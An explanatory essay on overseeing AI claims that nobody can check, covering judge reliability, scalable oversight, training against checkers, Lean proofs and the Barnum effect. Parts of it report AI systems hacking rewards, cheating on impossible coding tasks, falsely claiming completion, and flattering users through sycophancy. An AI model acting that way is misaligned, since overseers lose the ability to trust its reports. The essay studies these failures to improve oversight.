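# Overseeing AI claims that no one can check against the truth

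## What it means for a claim to be uncheckable

A claim is uncheckable when an overseer has to judge it without ground truth. The *overseer* is the person, group or system that judges an AI system's output and decides whether to accept or reward it. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, obtained independently of the claim being judged. Some outputs can be checked by a procedure that requires no trust in the AI system. For example, a program can be run against tests, and a proof can be run through a proof checker, which is software that verifies each step. Often there is no such procedure. People also ask AI systems why they behave as they do, what a partner meant, or how their childhood affected them, and whoever judges the reply seldom has the correct answer.

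Suppose that an AI, after some conversation about work, tells a user: "You left your job because you feared being compared with a colleague, as you were once compared with your brother." Psychotherapists would call this an *interpretation*. *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) quotes the psychotherapy researcher Clara Hill's definition of the term: a statement that goes beyond what the patient has said or recognized and gives a new meaning, reason or explanation for what the patient does, thinks or feels. Like the AI's claim, one of the review's examples links a feeling to an earlier family relationship: a therapist who has glanced at the clock suggests that the patient then felt as unimportant as they once did with their father. The review advises therapists to offer such statements as tentative hypotheses, but the AI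 gave its interpretation without any hedge.

The claim also contains several smaller claims, some of them about the past: that someone used to compare the user with a brother, and that someone at work compared the user with a colleague, or might have. School reports, family letters or the brother's own memories could provide evidence about the childhood comparison, and appraisal records could provide evidence about the one at work.

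The claim about motive is harder to check. "Because" implies that without the fear the user would have stayed or left later, and nobody can rerun the year without the colleague. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as messages the user wrote at the time, what they told a friend, and whether they had already begun to look elsewhere. A job application dated two months before the colleague arrived would count heavily against the claim. The user's own account is also evidence, although people can be wrong about their motives. The phrase "as you were once compared" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the two situations resemble each other, or that the older one produced the fear, and none of these documents would establish a causal link across twenty years.

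Finally, the sentence implies a prediction. If fear of comparison drives this user out of jobs, it should do so again when a similar colleague arrives. Anyone can test this by waiting, provided that someone first writes down what sort of colleague would count and how many years to allow. Even then, the user's leaving would lend the motive only modest support, since people leave jobs for many reasons, and staying could mean that the user has changed, perhaps through hearing the interpretation. Evidence for one part of the sentence also doesn't support the others. A school report that proves the childhood comparisons does not show that they motivate the user to leave jobs, even if it makes the whole sentence sound more convincing.

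### Four situations

The simplest case for an overseer is that a cheap check exists. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one function of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected output. It takes a fraction of a second, and it makes no difference who or what wrote the function. (A test covers only the inputs its author thought of, which leaves room for *reward hacking*, or raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.)

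Other answers come late, or are expensive or risky to get. No one can check in January whether a government will fall before June, but it is easy to check in July. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, gives the example of a document on company culture. Its quality is hard to judge by reading it, but may eventually affect profit, which is easy to measure. Griffin also compares three ways of training an AI to make money: on the value of a virtual trading wallet, on that of a real one, and on the valuation of a whole company. Each gives more direct feedback than the one before, but carries more financial and legal risk.

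A question may also have an answer that no one can find out. For example, a father either told his younger son at dinner one evening that his brother would have done better, or he did not. If the father has died, nobody else was listening, and no one wrote it down, no amount of money or patience will settle the question, because the only evidence left is the son's memory and there is nothing to compare it with.

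There may be no single right answer to what a quarrel was about. When a couple argue about the dishes, one may think the argument was about respect, the other that it was about exhaustion, and a friend who knows them both might fairly trace it to a planned move. More evidence could rule out some of these readings and still leave more than one. AI evaluation has the same difficulty, because developers often use a language model as a judge and validate it against human ratings, usually after combining several people's ratings of each item into one "gold label". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that several ratings can be correct when items are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle. A single label then makes a defensible verdict look like an error.

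A lost fact and an open meaning can look the same to an overseer, since in both cases competent people disagree and nothing settles it. But they call for different treatment. Pooling ten opinions makes sense when there is a fact, because each may be a noisy reading of it, but when there is none, pooling discards the finding that the question had several meanings. In the job example, the childhood comparisons can be checked with effort if the right people are still alive and willing to talk, and are otherwise lost. The prediction can be checked by waiting. The motive is hard to classify. The user may have had one decisive reason that nobody can now recover, or four reasons, in which case the question of which was *the* reason has no answer.

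### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

AI researchers use a related set of terms for how well people can judge an output. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopts alignment researcher Jan Leike's spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A *fuzzy task* lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. The paper adds the *hard-to-supervise task*, on which human judgment of the output is systematically wrong.

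A task can be fuzzy and still easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a picture of a bus, and people will argue over minibuses and trams, but almost anyone can tell whether an ordinary street scene contains a bus. Writing is similar, since readers can provide a reliable training signal without being able to define good writing. A task is hard to supervise when the judges' errors lean the same way. Adding more judges helps if their errors are scattered around the right answer, but if the errors lean the same way, it only makes everyone more confident.

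Writers use "fuzzy" in different ways. *Benchmarking real work* (2026), a post on measuring AI capabilities, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, which merges being fuzzy with being hard to supervise. The distinction is useful for claims about people. For example, most listeners can judge whether an explanation of a resignation sounds plausible, even though the question is fuzzy, but answers about whether the explanation is true may be hard to supervise, for instance if listeners favor explanations that tie a current problem to a childhood event.

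Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, to show how repeated testing can correct a whole field's systematic errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 forced them to drop it. Repeated testing works less well, they add, where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. They also worry that when an AI writes the assessment of whether an AI is safe, people might discover an error only by deploying a dangerous system. Repeated testing can hardly correct an interpretation of one person's resignation, because no one will repeat the resignation.

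### Reliability and validity

When ground truth is missing, the obvious alternative is to check whether judges agree. *Reliability* is how consistently independent judges, or repeated measurements, give the same result. *Validity* is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid, a standard point made in an overview of testing by the reference publisher EBSCO.

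Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong more often than right, as an invented example shows. Three judges read explanations of why ten people resigned, and a sealed file holds the true reasons. Eight explanations blame rivalry with a colleague, and four of those are true. The other two do not mention rivalry, and both are true. All three judges believe that rivalry causes most resignations, so each accepts the eight and rejects the two. They agree on all ten cases, which is perfect reliability, but they are right on only four, while tossing a coin would get five right on average. Without the file, an onlooker would see that the judges agree but could not tell how often they are right.

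Adding more judges helps only with errors that the judges do not share. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports that single human raters of AI-written interpretations reached a reliability of only about 0.49 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, while their averaged ratings reached an acceptable level. Averaging reduced the random differences between raters, but it would not have removed a bias they all shared.

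Clinicians can share a bias of this kind. In the Draw-a-Person test, a psychologist infers personality traits from a person's drawings of human figures. *Illusory Correlation* (2021), a reference article, describes how the researchers Chapman and Chapman asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing go with which traits. About 91% agreed that atypical eyes tend to indicate suspiciousness, and 82% that a large or emphasized head indicates intelligence. The Chapmans attributed these pairings to strong associations between the ideas. Clinicians can share such associations whether or not suspicious people tend to draw atypical eyes.

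For AI judges there are measurements of how much error is shared. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges, built from five freely downloadable models with two prompting styles each, choose the better of two answers in over a thousand pairs for which trusted labels existed. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.206. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

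n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10, the effective number of judges is about 3.5. By the same formula, adding more judges with that average correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or just under five. Three frontier models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93% each, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and their effective number was 1.4. The effective number reflects lost information and doesn't predict accuracy, since the majority vote of those three models was right on 93% of pairs. More importantly for uncheckable claims, calculating ρ requires knowing when each judge was wrong, so nobody can calculate it for judges of the job example.

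Experts who provide the reference may also disagree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether AI systems responded with suitable caution. On a sample of fifty answers, four AI judges found suitable caution in 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians found it in 52% and 70%. Afrasyab concludes that agreement among AI judges establishes reliability but not validity. That conclusion holds regardless of the sample, but it is less certain how lenient the AI judges were, because there were only fifty answers and the clinicians differed by 18 points.

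### How a judge's error becomes a model's habit

A mistaken verdict on one answer does limited damage. The damage grows when verdicts train the model, because training can turn judges' slight preference into a near-constant habit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model that turns those preferences into a score, called the *reward*. Training then shifts the main model toward answers with high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an idealized formula in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that a model at first answers half of all questions about motives with a childhood story and half with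 an admission that it cannot know, and that judges prefer the story in 62 comparisons out of 100. In the standard scoring model, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of about half a point. The trained model then tells the story 88% of the time at β = 4 and 98% of the time at β = 8.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor replies that agree with a user's error. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one, and scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest, so optimization amplified whichever tendency the reward already had.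 They contrast this with rewards such as unit tests, where favoring wrong answers counts as a fault in the specification. A reward learned from preferences may favor wrong answers without any such fault, because it can accurately record what the raters liked.

The bias can be trivial. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began using goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The company had trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward that, unknown to the developers, scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they later audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers given without the personality, it seems partly because the company reused model-written text as training data, and GPT-5.5 began training before anyone found the cause. Goblins are easy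 to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors that persist under human review to be mostly ones that reviewers fail to notice, because training on approval removes the others.

### Scalable oversight and stand-ins for truth

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2024), Leike described the underlying problem that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let overseers judge work they could not evaluate unaided. Many of these methods try to break a hard judgment into easier ones. The term's focus has shifted somewhat from overseers' scarce attention to their insufficient ability. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield cite a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human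 oversight and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. They also note that no leading AI company has been documented using such protocols in production.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), who gave the 2022 definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, also tried out a way of testing these methods called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get correct answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. In a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts, small groups of participants questioned an unreliable chatbot about exam problems and about stories they had no time to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the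 chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Sandwiching requires a source of correct answers, which the job example lacks, so success on exam questions is at best indirect evidence that the same method would work there.

When ground truth is missing, an oversight method measures something else, such as agreement, approval, consistency or later improvement. That is its *stand-in for truth*. For any such method, one can ask what the stand-in is and what would reveal its failure. In the sandwiching experiment, the stand-in was the participants' own judgment of the chatbot's replies, and the answer key revealed where that judgment was wrong. For the sentence about the job, the stand-in is most likely the user's agreement. One way to test it would be to give the same user a made-up explanation and see whether they agree with that too.

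## Proofs and programs, where a check exists

An overseer can often check a program with tests, or a proof with a proof checker, without relying on anyone's agreement. AI companies use the same checks to train their models, and several of the best-known AI results of 2026 have a machine-checked version.

### Training against a checker

Researchers call the training method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. It needs tasks that each come with a checker. The checker may be a set of unit tests for a programming task, a comparison with the known final answer for a calculation, or a proof checker for a theorem. The model receives one task and writes several answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then adjusts the model so that answers like the passing ones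 become more likely and answers like the failing ones less likely. The process repeats with another task.

In one common version, the adjustment depends on how an answer's reward compares with the average for its batch. If two answers out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing answer is 0.75 above the average and each failing one is 0.25 below it. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task, so the useful tasks are those the model solves only some of the time.

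No person has to read the answers, so most of the human effort goes into preparing tasks. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes AI agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, requires each task to have an instruction, a fixed starting state, an end state in which the task is done, and a program that inspects the computer and returns a score. The program must return 0 for the starting state and 1 for the end state. Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work, so the developers automated it.

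### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a core program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the kernel's result as binary, meaning that a proof either compiles or does not.

The prover need not be trusted, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. If each step follows, the theorem holds, however the model found the proof and however unreliable it is in other respects. Lean does have two loopholes that must be closed first. Its keyword "sorry" lets a writer leave a gap in a proof and carry on, and anyone can add an axiom, even one that assumes the theorem itself. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) therefore defines success as code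 that compiles with no "sorry" and no extra axioms.

That leaves the kernel, which many people have used and examined, and the formal statement of the theorem, which still requires human judgment. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. Someone who writes a theorem about differences and declares the variables to be natural numbers may receive a valid proof of something they didn't mean. Lean will not report an error, because nothing in the code records what they meant. According to SiliconANGLE, a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem, and to judge whether the result matters. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions tend to be much shorter.

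### Navier–Stokes: a true theorem and an unchecked explanation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that smooth three-dimensional motion can break down, settling a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The company published the proof in ordinary mathematical English and in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, writing and verifying the Lean version took a further 17 hours with the model GPT-6 Astra.

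The Lean check showed that the formal theorem is true. People still had to compare the theorem with the prize problem, whose official formulation offers four statements and asks for a proof of any one. OpenAI proved the two labeled C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In this result the fluid starts at rest, and the force sets it moving. The theorem therefore meets the official wording, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Lean cannot check which of these questions a person cares about.

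Bastounis and colleagues point out that a compiled Lean proof shows that a theorem is correct, but not that the written argument for it is. Their example is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot's code compiled, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who heard only that Lean had verified the proof would have believed the faulty version.

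Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One step in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, which makes it weaker because it requires more of the input. Another step, which bounds the effect of pressure, has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. The Lean proof works with its own versions of these steps, so the theorem holds. The paper's stronger versions may well be right too, but the Lean code provides no evidence for them.

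The mismatches arise because the AI system's code is accepted only if it compiles. The system will revise its translation until the code compiles, and if the original argument contains an error, it can succeed only by changing the argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that this problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Mathematicians can still compare one particular paper with its code, as the three of them did with help from GPT-6 Astra. They describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

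So even in mathematics, a verified answer can come with an unverified explanation.

### Unique Games: a proof that people could not yet read

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture roughly as the claim that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

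The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had yet understood it. The post quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward the conjecture for years and is married to Aaronson. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and found its citations often irrelevant. To learn what one central component was supposed to do, Moshkovitz asked GPT-6 Astra, which pieced the claims together from all over the paper.

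The certificate established that the conjecture is true before people knew why. Mathematicians still had to work out the idea behind the proof and see whether it helps with anything else. According to Moshkovitz, the proof rests on a new and bizarre recursive construction. Someone who read only the English paper would have had little basis for judging the proof, and might have been more impressed by a well-written false one.

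Some of the other results in the release have no such certificate. A catalogue of them, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". For those, a mathematician has to judge a long argument by reading it.

Later in October OpenAI published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, again with a Lean version. Many claims about which computing problems are too hard to solve quickly rest on this hypothesis. In *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) explained that the result would not establish that P equals NP or supply a practical shortcut for every difficult problem. Working out what follows from a theorem often requires further mathematics, and explaining it to the public is a matter of judgment.

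### Tests that cover too little

Programs rarely come with a complete formal statement of what they should do, so developers rely on tests, which a faulty program can pass. Similarly, a faulty checker can meet the condition in *UI-Mate* that it return 0 at the start and 1 at the reference end state. Suppose the instruction is to move a meeting to Friday, and the checker looks for a meeting on Friday. It correctly returns 0 before the agent begins and 1 when the meeting has moved, but it also returns 1 if the agent creates a second meeting on Friday and leaves the first where it was. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a separate stage that tests whether each checker fits the instruction and not just the reference solution.

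Developers can also hide the tests from the model. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, a model edits a large code base from a written description, and unit tests that it cannot see check the result. Hiding the tests makes it harder for a model to write code that works only on the tested inputs, but it does not make the tests cover more cases.

During training, a gap in the tests leads to reward hacking. The idealized formula from Shapira and colleagues, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model at first solves a task properly 5% of the time, exploits a gap in the tests 1% of the time and otherwise fails. Both kinds of passing answer earn a reward of 1. At β = 8, the trained model solves the task properly about 83% of the time and exploits the gap about 17% of the time. The developers would see a pass rate of over 99%. If the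 task has no proper solution and the model starts by exploiting the gap 1% of the time, the same training raises that rate to about 97%.

### Cheating on impossible tasks

Some evaluators deliberately use tasks that have no proper solution. Every pass on such a task is a cheat, so evaluators can count cheating without reading the code to judge whether each pass is honest, as they would have to on an ordinary task. The made-up explanation at the end of the previous section works the same way, because the tester knows beforehand that the user ought to reject it.

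Bowkis and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document in which Anthropic reported its tests of the model in April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. According to the same card, adding an instruction against such hacks reduced the rate to 12.5%. So the model could often refrain from cheating, and much of the default rate reflected the lack of an instruction against it.

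OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports a test by Apollo Research, which examines models for deceptive behavior. Given an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deceptive actions on its other tests of this kind. The figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 are not comparable, because Claude's counts attempts to get past the tests and GPT-5.5's counts false reports to the user. Both companies have since released newer models.

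Anyone who runs the program can easily expose a false report of this sort. Such reports are more worrying when there is nothing to run. If a model claims to have weighed several explanations of a resignation before choosing one, the user has no test that would show the claim is false.

### Answer keys that are wrong

A checker that compares answers with a key can't be more accurate than the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. Every problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess. The answers were numbers wherever possible, because a language model comparing formulas would have introduced its own errors. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 each.

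Astra's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the key. The researchers went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected the errors, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. An automated analysis also found two problems that left a convention open, so more than one number could be correct, and the researchers changed the key to accept the choices they had seen.

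If a developer had trained a model on the original key, the training would have penalized correct physics and rewarded the physicists' mistakes. The researchers caught the errors because someone could redo the calculation. If an AI and a therapist disagree about why a person left a job, there is no calculation to redo, and an onlooker will probably side with the therapist. Even in physics, a review that starts from disagreements will miss any problem on which the model and the key share a mistake.

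### Does the skill carry over?

AI companies can produce large numbers of checkable tasks, so it would help if training on them also improved answers that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues trace one version of this hope to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In this version, as reinforcement learning covers a wider range of tasks, most of them checkable, the skills should spread to other domains. This is plausible because a model that learns to look for counterexamples in mathematics might also notice that a user applied for other jobs before the supposedly threatening colleague arrived. Models also write well, although no program can check whether prose is good.

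Bowkis and colleagues think that models' success at writing is poor evidence that training on proofs and programs carries over to hard-to-supervise tasks. People judge writing reliably, so developers can train on human ratings of it, or on a model's criticism of its own drafts. The success may therefore come from direct training on writing and similar tasks, with little help from proofs and programs. If so, it gives no reason to expect similar success on hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack such reliable ratings.

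The physicists' experience loosely supports the same conclusion. Chandra and colleagues say that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a worthwhile question. They find that agents that calculate superbly are not good at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that physicists may find dull. The researchers say that they cannot quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

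*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested the transfer directly by separating two choices that usually go together: the kind of prompt a model trains on, and whether the reward comes from a verifier or from a reward model, which scores answers without checking them. Improvement in mathematics and code hardly depended on either choice. Training on chat prompts with a reward model did nearly as well as RLVR on mathematics. But improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model and grew as the training prompts became more open-ended. With a verifier, it leveled off regardless of the prompts. Skill carried over more readily from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the other way round.

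This is limited evidence against the simple form of the hope. The models were small and gave single replies without extended reasoning, whereas the leading companies train much larger models on long tasks. Chat training also improved mathematics, which suggests that training was partly bringing out abilities the models already had. More importantly, AI judges scored the open-ended answers. A reward model and a judge may reward the same features, which would raise the scores of models trained on a reward model whether or not their answers were truer.

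Developers could train on tasks closer to the uncheckable one, train on easy examples with known labels, or replace the checker with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Bowkis and colleagues consider the first option for research on AI honesty. Developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it could then design a better one. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may learn their faults. Nobody can measure how well the skill has carried over without a way to evaluate the new test.

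They suggest studying the problem on tasks where the researchers know the answer and the judges don't, such as completed research that is too recent for the model to have seen. An equivalent test for claims about people would use a set of resignations. Researchers would first have to establish the true reason for each one by some other means and withhold it from the judges and the models. They could then train one model on proofs and programs, leave another without that training, and count how often each gave the right reason.

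## The user's own agreement, from personality sketches to chatbots

The obvious way to check a claim about why someone left a job is to ask that person, who knows things nobody else does. Psychologists have long checked personality tests the same way, by asking people whether their results fit. The psychologist Bertram Forer called this *personal validation* and ran a classroom experiment to show how badly it can mislead.

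### Forer's experiment

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, describes giving 39 introductory psychology students a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and a quiz that day let Forer seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion. Each sketch had 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and another described the reader as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved.

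The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the sketch captured their own. Then they marked each statement in the sketch true, false or uncertain. The sketch averaged about 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5. They rated the questionnaire just as highly. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

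The students were right about themselves. Almost everyone is self-critical at times, and 38 of the 39 marked that statement true. Their mistake was to credit the questionnaire, since a statement that is true of nearly everyone will fit whether or not the test measures anything.

The overall ratings were also higher than the students' own marks justified. Sixteen students gave the sketch the top rating of 5, but only two had marked all 13 statements true. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that people's judgments of a whole description are more misleading than their judgments of its separate statements. But no student received a genuine individual sketch, so the experiment could not show whether they would have rated one higher.

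### When people accept a description

Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the research that followed in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*. People usually rate a general description as more accurate when told it was written for them, and they accept favorable descriptions more readily than unfavorable ones. The status of the person delivering the description matters little unless the description is unfavorable. Two studies found no significant difference between computer and human scoring.

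In one experiment in the review, Harris and Greene (1984) made the comparison that Forer's lacked, giving students generic feedback, real feedback from an established personality inventory, and feedback that reversed their real scores. The students rated the generic feedback as more accurate than the real feedback, but also as less individual. Dickson and Kelly conclude that people can tell whether a description is distinctive when asked directly, but probably don't consider it otherwise. They reject the idea that people are simply gullible, because many of the statements do fit and people have nothing to compare them with. When shown their real profile alongside its opposite, advanced students reliably picked the real one, but second-year students did so in only one of two experiments.

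Reading a description can also change how people rate themselves. In a 1974 experiment covered by the same review, people read an astrological profile that described them as high or low in dominance and love of change. Those who read the "high" version later rated themselves higher on these traits. Asking them afterward whether the profile was accurate would have partly measured the effect of reading it.

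Fake tests still convince people. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports on 2,269 psychology students who took a short fake test online. Of these, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists.

People respond to AI-written descriptions in much the same way. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 238 people invented predictions about their investment behavior, which supposedly came from an AI, astrology or personality psychology. The half randomly assigned favorable predictions rated them as more valid and more personal than the other half rated their unfavorable ones. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) compared personality profiles based on an AI chat to those from a standard questionnaire. Users rated the accuracy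 of both at about 4 out of 5, with no significant difference. Forer's students rated their astrology sketch at least as highly, so these ratings don't show that the chatbot's profiles were accurate.

Many users on Chinese social media describe the chatbot DeepSeek's fortune-telling as highly accurate, and some call it "scarily" accurate. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to people's tendency to notice what confirms their beliefs. The platforms also reward success stories, and skeptics seldom join the discussion.

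### What people know about their own reasons

Forer's statements described traits, but the AI's claim about the job concerns a cause, and people may not know the causes of their own behavior. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

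In one of their experiments, 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had mattered, many with a worried glance at the interviewer.

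In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, some of them without its description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. So the readers' reports about themselves were as mistaken as outsiders' guesses.

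Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge some weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. In the shop, people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so people who gave another reason could have been naming a more important one.

The main reply came from Ericsson and Simon (1980), who argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can report what they were paying attention to, especially during the task or soon afterward. Reports are inaccurate when researchers ask about something people never attended to and have to infer. The shoppers were looking at the stockings and presumably not thinking about left and right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related philosophical objection, that the stockings experiment tested knowledge of what caused a decision process rather than of the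 process itself.

More recent evidence favors self-knowledge, at least for some choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or movies that differed on nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, these reports correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for movies. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, judged the weights less accurately than the person who had made the choices. This suggests that people drew on more than inference from their own behavior.

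Explaining why one left a job is much harder. The participants in that study reported on choices they had just made, and the researchers listed the possible influences for them. The user made one decision, perhaps years ago, and has no such list. They may well remember what they were thinking at the time, for instance that they dreaded the weekly sales ranking. But an interpretation by definition goes beyond what the person has recognized, so it often involves the kind of cause they are least able to report reliably.

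### Freud on the patient's yes and no

Sigmund Freud discussed this problem in the 1937 paper "Constructions in Analysis". A construction is an analyst's account of a forgotten part of the patient's early life. Freud began with a critic's complaint that psychoanalysts play "heads I win, tails you lose": if the patient agrees, the interpretation is right, and if the patient objects, the objection is resistance, which also shows that the interpretation is right.

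Freud held that neither a yes nor a no from the patient shows whether a construction is correct. A yes may be sincere, but it may also be empty or help the patient avoid a more painful truth that the analyst has not yet found. It has value only if the patient then produces new memories that complete and extend the construction. Freud considered a no even less useful. It is occasionally justified disagreement and more often resistance, but the analyst can safely conclude only that the construction is incomplete. Freud therefore relied on indirect signs, such as a slip of the tongue, a related association, or the patient's remark that they had never thought of that. If nothing further came of a construction, he thought the analyst should accept that it was a mistake.

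The critic's complaint can be put mathematically. Let H be the interpretation, and suppose that the patient must answer yes or no. Then

P(H) = P(H | yes) × P(yes) + P(H | no) × P(no)

The probability of H before the answer is therefore an average of its probabilities after each answer. If a yes raises the probability, a no must lower it. An analyst who counts both answers as support for H makes an arithmetic error, regardless of what is true about the unconscious.

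Freud's stated position avoids this error because it gives neither reply much weight. But the indirect signs it relies on are also hard to judge, because the analyst decides which associations are relevant and how long to wait before giving up, and a patient who talks for months will produce many associations. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that psychoanalysis is unfalsifiable, since its followers could explain any behavior after the fact. Another philosopher, Adolf Grünbaum, replied that Freud's theories do make testable claims, and thought the bigger problem was that analysts influence what their patients say. New memories may also be products of suggestion. Freud also cited patients' recovery, which is a separate kind of evidence. An analyst could answer part of Popper's objection by writing down beforehand which signs would count against a construction, and by when.

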